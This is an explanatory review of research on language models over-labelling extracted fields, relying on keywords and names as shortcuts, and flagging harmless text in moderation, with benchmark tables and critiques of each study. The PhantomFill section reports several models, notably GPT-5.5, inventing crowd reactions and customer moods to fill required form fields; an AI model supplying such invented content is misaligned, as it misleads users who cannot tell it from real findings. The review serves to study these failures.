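Two 2026 benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, treat empty fields differently. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) separates omission, where the model misses a value that exists, from hallucination, where it supplies a value for a field that should be null. The July *ExtractBench* (2026), which covers business documents, gives credit for a correct null and counts an invented value against both precision and recall. This penalises over-labelling, but a program that always returns null can still score well on a mostly blank form. If 70 of 100 single-value fields are empty, it gets 70% precision and 70% recall.

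*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of handwritten prescriptions from India, avoids this problem by reporting separate rates for how often a model leaves absent fields blank, attempts clear fields, and attempts hard-to-read fields. A model that returned an empty form would score 100% on the first and 0% on the other two. The benchmark also counts invented drugs separately from invented clinic details, because only an invented drug can directly harm a patient. No model tested was best on every measure.

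### When the form has no place for "none"

Some forms make a correct answer impossible. *PhantomFill* (Usman, July 2026) gave 13 models a social-media post with its number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies. The models had to describe how people had reacted, using ordinary prose, a form where every field allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", and a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative reaction. The table gives the share of answers in which a model made up a reaction.

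| Model | Prose | Form with a "none" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. GPT-5.5's results are strong evidence for this, because only the answer format changed. The evidence is weaker for the open models, which already invented reactions in most of their prose answers. Haiku and Opus have low rates in the last column because they usually refused to fill in the form. Refusing is honest, but software that requires a completed form would treat it as a failure.

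The 100% for GPT-5.5 is the share of forms in which it made up at least one field. Usman also tested support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, and GPT-5.5 again made something up in every form with required fields. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 tickets and complaints in 3, but it never invented a quotation. It could write "no quote available" in the quotation field, but it had to choose the mood from a fixed list.

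A benchmark can instruct models to over-label. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, prompts models to return the first option on a required field's fixed list if they can't find the value and the field has no default. A model that follows this instruction will produce a false label, and someone who sees only the output can't tell it from a real finding.

### Why the rates differ so much

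The SciERC researchers tested the same Qwen model on seven other datasets with a short prompt and a longer one. Their results show how much the rate depends on the task and the prompt. The short prompt is the one described above. The longer one defines each relation, tells the model to answer "no relation" unless there is a clear sign of a relation, and includes 10 demonstrations.

| Dataset | Material | Share of null pairs | Rate, short prompt | Rate, longer prompt |
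|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | News and web text | 79.4% | 55.6% | 28.7% |
| NYT11 | News | 64.1% | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| SciERC | AI papers | 90.2% | 96.9% | 68.9% |
| FOBIE | Biology papers | 73.2% | 99.8% | 52.9% |
| DDI | Drug interactions | 83.0% | 83.8% | 55.6% |
| SemEval | General text | 17.4% | 95.4% | 68.3% |

The other two datasets are revised versions of TACRED, and their rates were close to TACRED's. The longer prompt lowered the rate on every dataset, nearly halving it on FOBIE but making little difference on NYT11. Subject matter alone can't explain the pattern, because TACRED and NYT11 both contain news.

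The number of false relations a model adds depends on both how often it mislabels null pairs and what share of the pairs are null. With the short prompt, Qwen's rate was much higher on SemEval than on TACRED. But only 174 of 1,000 SemEval pairs would be null, so Qwen would add about 166 false relations. In 1,000 TACRED pairs, 794 would be null, and it would add about 441.

A larger model helps more with some prompts than with others. On SciERC, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct still had a rate of 86.9% with the short prompt, only 10 points below the 14B model, but its rate with the longer prompt was 33.4%, about half that of the smaller model. The effect of an added instruction also depends on the model. In a test with only 10 trials per model, Usman told models not to infer sentiment. Phi-4 14B stopped inventing reactions in the form with required fields and returned nulls, while GPT-5.5 still invented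 them every time.

Even a rate for one model and one type of form may not apply to a new subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a public reaction in 90% of the forms with required fields, but it refused to complete any of the 20 forms about untranscribed calls. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage a model more from inventing a particular person's words than from generalising about a crowd. The ticket form also asked for an exact quotation, which may have made the missing information more obvious.

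## How do experiments show that a model is following a keyword?

Sun and colleagues give an example of keyword overfocus in which ChatGPT labeled the topic of a text as "news" when the text begins "The news agency reports that the government". They attribute this error to the opening words, and write that frequent words, or words closely associated with the task, sometimes lead ChatGPT to ignore the context.

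The answer alone can't confirm this. "News" is a fair if unhelpful description of a news report, and ChatGPT might have given it however the text began. One way to check is to replace "The news agency reports" with "Officials confirmed" and leave the rest unchanged. The text would still be about the government, so the answer should stay the same. If it changed from "news" to "politics", the opening words had caused the original answer.

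The basic test for keyword overfocus is to change a word without changing what makes the label right, and see whether the model's answer changes. A researcher can also keep the word, rewrite the rest of the text so that a different label is right, and see whether the model still gives its old answer.

A review that contains the word "terrible" is usually negative, so a model that ignored the word would make more mistakes. But a model relies too much on the word if it labels "I expected something terrible and loved every minute" as negative because "terrible" appears in it.

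The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides shortcuts into two groups. A model picks up "acquired" shortcuts from the demonstrations in its prompt and "instinctive" ones from its training. Acquired shortcuts are easier to test because researchers can plant them in the demonstrations.

### Planting a word in the demonstrations

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, did this with film reviews, among other texts. Their prompts contained four reviews labelled positive or negative. They added a neutral word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every review that had one of the two labels. If that label was "positive", a model could get all four labels right either by judging the reviews or by looking for the added words.

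They then added the same words to test reviews with the other label. A model that judged the review would still answer "negative", but one that looked for the added words would answer "positive". The paper gives the neutral word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another, but neither word indicates whether the reviewer liked the film.

The table shows the results on SST2, a standard set of film reviews. GPT-2 and OPT are open models from 2019 and 2022, and the number after "OPT" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

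| Model | Normal accuracy | Change with added word | Change with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 50.21% | −0.21 points | −4.10 points |
| GPT2-large | 63.32% | −51.12 | −48.08 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.08% | −5.75 | −21.83 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.12% | −0.82 | −27.36 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.51% | −8.51 | −23.61 |
| OPT-13B | 96.03% | −20.63 | −33.72 |

The clearest evidence comes from GPT2-large, whose accuracy fell to about 12% with the added word, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the word had only made its labels more random, accuracy should have stayed nearer 50%. OPT-13B's accuracy fell to 75.4% with the word and 62.3% with the sentence, so it must still have classified many reviews by their content.

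Tang and colleagues found large losses in accuracy when the added words were in both the demonstrations and the test reviews. When the words were only in the demonstrations, OPT-13B lost just 1.56 points with the word and 3.56 with the sentence. When they were only in the test reviews, accuracy changed by less than 4 points.

A single demonstration was enough to create the shortcut. In prompts with eight demonstrations, adding the sentence to one of them lowered accuracy more than adding it to half. The effect was strongest when the added text came at the end and weakest when its position varied. The choice of word made little difference, and models even learned to associate a writing style, Shakespearean English, with a label.

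Adding demonstrations generally reduced the loss. This fits Sun and colleagues' suggestion that keyword overfocus comes partly from too few demonstrations, although Tang and colleagues tried only two to eight.

### Are larger models more easily misled?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Part of their evidence is that the added word lowered GPT2-large's score by an average of 33.71 points across three datasets, compared with 1.04 for GPT2-base. But GPT2-base scored about 50% on all three, no better than guessing, so its small drop does not show that it avoided the shortcut. On product reviews, however, the added sentence lowered GPT2-base's score by 42.52 points, more than the 34.58-point drop for OPT-13B.

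The OPT models make a better comparison because all four could do the task. Testing them on four datasets with two kinds of added text gives eight comparisons. The conclusion depends heavily on OPT-13B, which had the largest loss in six of the eight. There is no trend among the smaller models, since OPT-6.7B lost more than OPT-1.3B in four comparisons and less in the other four.

In the same paper's extraction tasks, however, the larger model lost less accuracy. One task was to find the director's name in a question about a film. Tang and colleagues put markers such as "##" around the director's name in the demonstrations, but around an actor's name in the test question. When the marker was a word, OPT-1.3B lost 15.60 points and OPT-13B lost 6.60, although their normal accuracy was almost the same. On a second task, finding departure dates in flight requests, they lost 7.48 and 2.85 points.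 Tang and colleagues write that larger models did worse in extraction too, but these figures show the opposite.

Song and colleagues repeat the claim that larger models are more easily misled by a bad pattern, and cite several other studies for it. They suggest this is because larger models are better at learning patterns in general and can learn a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, while smaller models can't.

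### When following the pattern is reasonable

A model that follows a consistent pattern in its prompt may not be making an error. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023) studied prompts whose examples fit more than one task. For example, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or subject.

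The researchers gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen such demonstrations, then tested them on texts where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. For each rule *h*, they measured the share of answers that matched it:

accuracy on *h* = answers that match *h* / all test texts

The two shares add up to 100%, so a model with no preference would score 50% on each. Both the original GPT-3 and the version trained to follow instructions strongly preferred sentiment to the other features, including the presence of single words such as "food". In tasks with pairs of sentences, the original tended to follow surface features, such as whether the sentences shared words, while the instruction-trained version preferred meaning.

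Si and colleagues point out that a user could have intended either rule. For example, a user might want to sort reviews by whether they end in an exclamation mark, and a model that sorted them by sentiment would be wrong. Across the tasks, the instruction-trained GPT-3 followed the less usual rule for 30.5% of test texts when the prompt did not state a rule. Explicitly telling it to use that rule raised the share by 24.2 points, to only about 55%.

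In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the intended task was clearer because the labels were words such as "positive" and "negative". A person would probably ignore "water" at the end of a review, so a model that relies on that word has made a mistake, but it learned the mistake from the prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that demonstrations can mislead these models, but weaker evidence that they follow keywords when the demonstrations don't encourage it. In practice, the risk is that a prompt contains such a pattern by accident, for instance if every example of a complaint in a prompt about customer emails mentions a refund.

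These models are old, but two 2026 studies, neither of which involves labelling, suggest that newer training methods do not remove the problem. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), researchers trained models to work out calculations such as (*a* − *b*) × *c* step by step. The models skipped the middle step more often when *c* made the result easy to guess. For example, when *c* is 0, the result is 0 whatever *a* and *b* are. Skipping the step is harmless in that case, but it shows that a model trained to write out its reasoning can still use a shortcut.

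*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested an agent that learned through rewards when to search the web and when to run code. Researchers planted a meaningless tag in factual questions during training, then added it to maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the paper's measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2. But when they planted tags related to code in the maths training problems, the tags barely increased the use of code on factual questions, which suggests that a cue does not necessarily become a shortcut even if it always accompanies one kind of problem.

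### Swapping the names in a relation

Names can act as keywords too. In entity bias, a model guesses a relation from the names mentioned rather than from the sentence's meaning. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether Gates was a founder or a visitor in that context. It answered "founder". When they replaced the names with placeholders, one for any of three technology founders and the other for any of three companies, it answered "visitor". The shortcut is instinctive, since the prompt contained no demonstrations that could have taught it.

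The names in a sentence are also legitimate evidence. "She was born in" followed by a name can state a city or a country of birth, depending on the name. When Wang, Mo and colleagues used unexplained placeholders, GPT-3.5's F1 was 37.9%, compared with 71.8% when the prompt listed possible names for each placeholder. The strange wording may have caused some of the difference, but a model clearly needs information about what kind of thing each name refers to.

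A fair test therefore replaces each name with another of the same type. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, built a method called ENTRE to do this on TACRED. They first removed examples with wrongly marked names, then drew replacements at random from about 902,000 names of people and 25,000 names of organisations.

In tests of two encoder models, LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7% to 45.0%, a relative loss of 38% (the paper reports 44%), and IRE's fell from 74.6% to 49.3%. Keyword overfocus therefore also occurs in models that don't generate their answers as text.

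In one example, a staffing firm called Hollister Inc "lost 20 of its 85 employees". LUKE correctly labeled 85 as the firm's number of employees. After ENTRE changed the firm's name to Yoruba Academy, LUKE labeled the relation "alternate names", which would make 85 another name for the academy.

Another example connects keyword overfocus with over-labelling. The original sentence was about a loan agreement, and LUKE correctly found no relation between the two marked names. After ENTRE replaced the names with "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", LUKE answered "members". It produced the same answer when given only the new names.

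### How hard is the test?

ENTRE's figures are close to a worst case because a model fails an example if any one of up to 200 name swaps misleads it. After each round, the method swaps names again only in the examples the model still gets right. If each swap had an independent 1% chance of misleading a model, the model would withstand all 200 only 13% of the time. A model's score can therefore drop sharply under ENTRE even if a single swap rarely misleads it.

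Wang, Mo and colleagues tested RoBERTa, another encoder model, on the finished set of swapped sentences. Its F1 fell from 71.1% to 62.3%, a much smaller loss than LUKE's. This suggests that much of LUKE's loss came from the repeated search for names that would mislead it, although the models differ in other ways.

Replacing a name with another of the same type doesn't always produce a natural sentence. ENTRE put the name Matti Koistinen into a report about a mother whose daughter had been killed, though Matti is a man's name in Finland. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025) criticises ENTRE's swaps for ignoring meaning. Its test, DREB, generates several versions of each sentence and uses GPT-2 to select the most natural one. To keep the test hard, DREB also uses a separate model, trained on names alone, to choose replacements that reveal as little as possible about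 the relation.

In *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) changed the names in sentences such as "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", making only one random swap per sentence. They replaced names with others that appear in the same relation ("Michelangelo painted the Scream"), others of the same type ("Barack Obama"), or others of a different type ("Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall"), or hid them. The new statements are often false, but each still describes someone creating something.

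All three studies tested LUKE, which makes it possible to compare the designs:

| Test | How the new names were chosen | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolano and colleagues, same relation | One random swap of both names | 72.0% | 64.9% |
| Nolano and colleagues, same type | One random swap of both names | 72.0% | 57.3% |
| Nolano and colleagues, different type | One random swap of both names | 72.0% | 31.7% |
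| Wang, Hooi and colleagues | Up to 200 rounds of random swaps | 72.7% | 45.0% |
| He and colleagues, TACRED | Names that reveal little about the relation | 70.8% | 44.4% |
| He and colleagues, Re-TACRED | Names that reveal little about the relation | 88.9% | 39.4% |

The second row probably best shows how LUKE performs on unfamiliar names, and its loss of 14.7 points is about half of ENTRE's. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Nolano and colleagues could use only the 6,277 test sentences in which both names had an entry in Wikidata, a public database, while the 72.0% comes from the full test set of 15,509.

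Nolano and colleagues report an average F1 loss of 48.5% across seven models. That figure includes the tests that used names of the wrong type or hid the names, which remove useful evidence as well as the shortcut. In the six tests that used names from the same relation or of the same type, the average loss works out to about 30%.

A swap can also change the right answer. If "He lives in Italy" becomes "He lives in Rome", the relation changes from country of residence to city of residence. Nolano and colleagues checked for this and found that it rarely affected their results.

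### Taking away the sentence

The opposite approach is to keep the names and hide the rest of the text. If a model still gives the right relation, the names alone were enough. Wang, Hooi and colleagues report that names act as shortcuts for more than 70% of the examples in TACRED and its revised versions. One reason is that the same names recur often. TACRED's 15,509 test examples have only 420 different subject names, and the company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 examples.

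If the 70% figure includes TACRED's many null instances, a model could score well by answering "no relation" whenever it had no sentence to read. The test shows that TACRED is a poor measure of reading, because a model can get many answers right without the sentence. It doesn't show that a model ignores the sentence when it has one. The name swaps are needed to find out whether the model relies on the names.

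### When unfamiliar names produce "no relation"

The models in Nolano and colleagues' study tended to answer "no relation" rather than replace one relation with another. SuRE, one of these models, gave this answer slightly less often than the gold annotation on the normal test (−1.1%), but far more often after the researchers replaced both names with others of the same type (+31.3%). The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which "no relation" is by far the most common label.

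This is the reverse of over-labelling, and it lowers recall. It also suggests a different dependence on names from the one in the Bill Gates example. GPT-3.5's strong association with the names overrode the sentence in that example, whereas SuRE seems to have needed a familiar pair of names to extract the relation stated in the sentence.

Nolano and colleagues also checked whether the models at least chose relations that suited the new types of name, such as a relation that can hold between two organisations. Except in tests that hid the names, the models did so about half the time at most. They therefore seem to have depended more on the particular names than on the types.

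### Name bias in newer language models

The tests on TACRED mostly involve encoder models. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) applied the same idea to 16 open language models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They wrote sentences whose label should not depend on the name used. In one, X published an ambitious policy plan but "its funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The right label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

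Researchers filled sentences with the names of countries, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies. In English, Russian and Chinese, the models tended to label Western countries more favourably than those of the Global South, and left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones. The researchers call this "prior-driven hallucination" because the model relies on its associations with the name rather than on the text.

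Larger models had an average bias of 0.105, compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. That does not mean that they gave more wrong labels. For each sentence, the researchers turn the model's probabilities for the possible labels into a score *s*, where higher is more favourable. They then compare the score for one name with the scores for all names:

bias on one sentence = (*s* − mean of *s* over all names) / standard deviation of *s* over all names

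Suppose a model correctly chooses the label "not credible" for every country, with a probability of 89% for Sweden, 91% for Algeria and about 90% for most others. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, Sweden's bias is still +1 and Algeria's is −1. The final figure averages these values over many sentences, so it measures how consistently a model favours a name, even if the differences are too small to change any label. Larger models have a higher figure, possibly only because their preferences are more consistent.

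Elbouanani and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions had less bias than the base versions (0.346 compared with 0.432). Bias was slightly higher when prompts included demonstrations. They did not test closed models such as GPT or Gemini, because of the cost.

Another study from the same month, *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), asked open models for facts about things that the question described only indirectly. The indirect descriptions made recall harder, but less so for larger models, and real personal names caused no consistent bias. This task differs from labelling because the model must supply a fact from memory instead of reading it in the text. Still, the two results together give little support for a general rule that larger models depend more on names.

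### Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers chose the words to test in advance. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava describe a method that looks for shortcuts in a dataset and then checks whether a model uses them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Each example has two sentences and a label for whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

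A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short rule that a computer can check. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that occur unusually often with one label and confirms the link on separate examples. For MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.

A model may not use every pattern in the data. To test whether it uses a particular one, the method has GPT-4o edit examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. For example, if the first sentence says that a museum is open every day, the second could change from "The museum is not open on Sundays" to "The museum closes on Sundays", which removes the word "not" but keeps the contradiction. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label is still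 correct. If the edit clearly lowers the probability that BERT gives to "contradiction", BERT was using the pattern.

By this test, BERT used 9 of the 10 patterns and RoBERTa used 6. The table shows five of the patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. The second-to-last column gives the average change in the label's probability after the edit.

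| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after edit | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| The second is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
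| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last pattern has the strongest link to its label, but the test did not show that either model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The principle is sound, but the example is doubtful because the average change of 7.4 points is nearly as large as the 7.9 for negation. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for the change to be statistically significant. RoBERTa's results are better evidence because its probabilities changed by less than 3 points for three patterns that BERT used.

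The researchers also tried film reviews, where the method found lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". It could test 13 of these patterns on BERT, and none counted as a shortcut. Rewording the reviews to remove the listed words while keeping the opinion changed the probability by less than one point on average. This shows only that BERT did not depend on the particular words in each list. It may still rely on other words that express an opinion.

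The edits are fairly reliable, as 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the right label when checked. But a single edit often removes several patterns at once, so the change can overstate the effect of any one of them. The method also can't find shortcuts that are too complex for a short rule, such as a text's general tone. On online comments, it showed that mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation raised both models' toxicity ratings.

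## Do sensitive words alone get harmless text flagged?

Websites use classifiers, and now language models, to find hate speech and toxic comments. This task is the best-studied practical case of keyword overfocus, because slurs, insults and the names of social groups are prominent words that often appear in hostile text but also appear in harmless text.

A classifier that relied on sensitive words would flag harmless text that contains them, such as a post that quotes a slur to object to it. It would also miss hostile text that doesn't contain them, such as a politely worded stereotype. Researchers usually measure the first error by the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags.

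### Offensive words and false positives

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested how far offensive words explain these errors. They used comments that human annotators had judged harmless, drawn from three datasets: IsHate and SBIC, which contain posts from several platforms, and Civil Comments, which contains comments from news sites. GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained an insult, slur or profanity. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then answered yes or no to whether each comment was toxic and also rated its toxicity from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a flag.

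The study's counts give these rates:

| Dataset | Answer | False-positive rate with offensive words | False-positive rate without | Share of all false positives that had no offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | Yes or no | 73.2% | 7.9% | 26% |
| IsHate | Rating | 56.7% | 3.0% | 15% |
| SBIC | Yes or no | 35.8% | 7.2% | 42% |
| SBIC | Rating | 18.0% | 2.4% | 32% |
| Civil Comments | Yes or no | 48.8% | 5.6% | 70% |
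| Civil Comments | Rating | 17.5% | 0.9% | 52% |

GPT-4o flagged harmless comments 5 to 19 times as often when they contained offensive words. But most harmless comments contain no offensive words, so comments without them still account for many of the false positives. Wang, Yu and colleagues report that such comments make up roughly half of the false positives, though the share ranges from 15% to 70%.

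If GPT-4o had flagged comments with offensive words no more often than other comments, its false positives on the yes-or-no question would have fallen by 66% on IsHate, 46% on SBIC and 26% on Civil Comments. These figures are probably upper limits for the effect of the words themselves, because a comment that contains an insult may also be ruder in other ways. On Civil Comments, the model still did not flag about half of the comments with offensive words when asked one question, and more than four in five when asked the other.

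All eleven models compared on Civil Comments had a higher false-positive rate when the text contained offensive words. Larger models tended to flag harmless text less often than smaller ones.

### Associations with topics

Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining errors come from associations between topics and toxicity. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B to describe who might have written a short comment and in what situation. They measured how much more strongly each topic featured in the description than in the comment. Politics, conspiracy and debate stood out more in descriptions for wrongly flagged comments than for comments the model had correctly passed. Given the comment "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described a heated argument in an online forum.

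The researchers also tested directly whether sensitive words cause false positives, because an imagined scene doesn't show why the model flagged the comment. They put a phrase such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:" before 5,000 harmless comments and compared the results with those for a neutral phrase about "something" and "someone". The largest change was in GPT-3.5, whose false-positive rate rose from 0.98% to 2.14% with one such phrase. That phrase also raised Llama's rate from 5.56% to 6.62%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate never rose by more than 0.26 percentage points.

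Topics therefore had a real but small effect. On the same dataset and rating scale, offensive words were associated with a difference of about 17 points for GPT-4o. Adding a phrase is a weak test of topic, because the comment keeps its original topic, but the small effect leaves most of the false positives without offensive words unexplained.

### Harmless words can act as keywords too

A comment without offensive words can still contain a word that misleads the model. Wang, Yu and colleagues quote several wrongly flagged comments that contain the word "you", such as "Yes you are" and "Can you read?". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this word on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

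Among comments that fewer than half of the human raters had called toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 50.9% of those with four or more such words. The corresponding rates for a single human rater, judged against the other raters, were 5.9% and 10.0%.

The researchers then replaced "you" with "they" and made similar changes to related words. This lowered Haiku's flag rate on clearly harmless comments deep in a thread from 28.4% to 19.5%, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless comments raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they".

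This is strong evidence of keyword overfocus in a current model, but the word "you" explains only part of the pattern. Removing four or more uses of "you" and related words lowered Haiku's rate by 12 points, but comments with that many were about 39 points above comments with none. Comments that address someone may also contain more disagreement. Some edits also change the tone. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but it insults the person addressed, and Haiku's decision to flag it is easy to defend.

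Haiku flagged 22% of all comments while the raters flagged only 7.6%, so it may have used a broader definition of toxicity. To check this, Yue and Vance had seven models each flag only as many comments as the raters did. All seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more sensitive words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

Such an error can produce a false research finding. Under Haiku's labels, toxicity appears to rise by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply because deeper replies contain the word "you" more often, whereas it falls by 0.12 points under the raters' labels. Showing Haiku the comment each reply answered made the false rise larger.

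### Group names in otherwise identical sentences

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested group names with HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. They used 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. They compared error rates on identical templates:

excess error for a group = its error rate − the average error rate for the other six groups

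The four models, all tested in September 2026, were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%.

Group names alone caused few false positives. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves and which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates shared by all groups, GLM's excess error for Black people was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. HateCheck's sentences are short and have been public since 2021, so models may do worse on real posts.

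Group names mattered more in hostile sentences than in harmless ones. Hy4 missed hostility towards women 8.3 points more often than the same hostility towards other groups, and DeepSeek missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about trans people. Changing the group name can therefore make a model miss hostility as well as flag harmless text.

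### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is a hard case because the same word can express friendship or contempt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested models on IYKYK, an existing dataset of 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

The researchers compared these judgements with the output of four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The audit dates from November 2026, but most of these systems came out in 2024. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

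κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas were between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one.

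A simple keyword filter would produce the same result as WildGuard, but the audit doesn't prove that WildGuard works like one. All 300 posts contained a slur, so the audit didn't measure how often WildGuard would flag similar posts without one. Its makers also designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, not to classify slurs, but the researchers counted any flag as "derogatory".

The researchers asked the general models and Omni-Moderation to classify the posts again with a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 for reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that each post's author belonged to the group. The human annotators had this instruction from the start, but the shorter prompt left it out, so some of the original disagreement may come from missing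 information.

### Hostile text without hostile words

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes implied hate as far harder to detect than explicit hate. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues found both kinds of error when they asked four small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B) to identify ableism towards autistic people.

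The models labelled almost every sentence with an explicit slur as ableist, even when the speaker was quoting someone else to disagree with them. They also frequently flagged "aspie" and "autie" when autistic people used these words for themselves. But they often missed harmful stereotypes that contained no obviously negative words.

The models also failed to flag sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", although the prompt included 58 demonstrations in which human annotators had labelled such language as ableist. They did not learn a link between words and a label that the demonstrations repeated many times, whereas in the planted-word experiments a single demonstration could create a shortcut. Rizvi and colleagues think the models associate medical language with neutrality. The models may also have missed some of the demonstrations, which were in a long file of examples.

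The study gives no rate for either kind of keyword error. The researchers based their description on their own reading of the answers, including a close analysis of 100 labels and the models' explanations. The prompt limited those explanations to fewer than five words.

Positive words can also mislead a model. In an example from *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a system missed veiled malice about the persecution of a minority in a text that contained words such as "enjoy".

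*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both errors with memes. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, two older models, flagged a harmless meme that contained the word "Jewish". Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2-7B failed to flag a meme that put the caption "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed migrant family. The word "Jewish" probably caused the first error, but the researchers didn't check this by testing the meme with another word in its place.

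### Keyword or policy?

A model that flags every slur may be following a rule rather than misreading the text. If a website bans slurs in all contexts, flagging a reclaimed one is correct under its policy. ShieldGemma's standard policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a group, so it could support either flagging a reclaimed slur or allowing it. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do. Yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of two of the three slurs at high rates, which is harder to explain by its policy.

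Changing the policy but not the text is one way to separate the explanations. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But for the n-word, the average probability of a violation fell almost as much for derogatory uses (0.13) as for reclaimed ones (0.15), so the new rule did little to help ShieldGemma tell the two uses apart.

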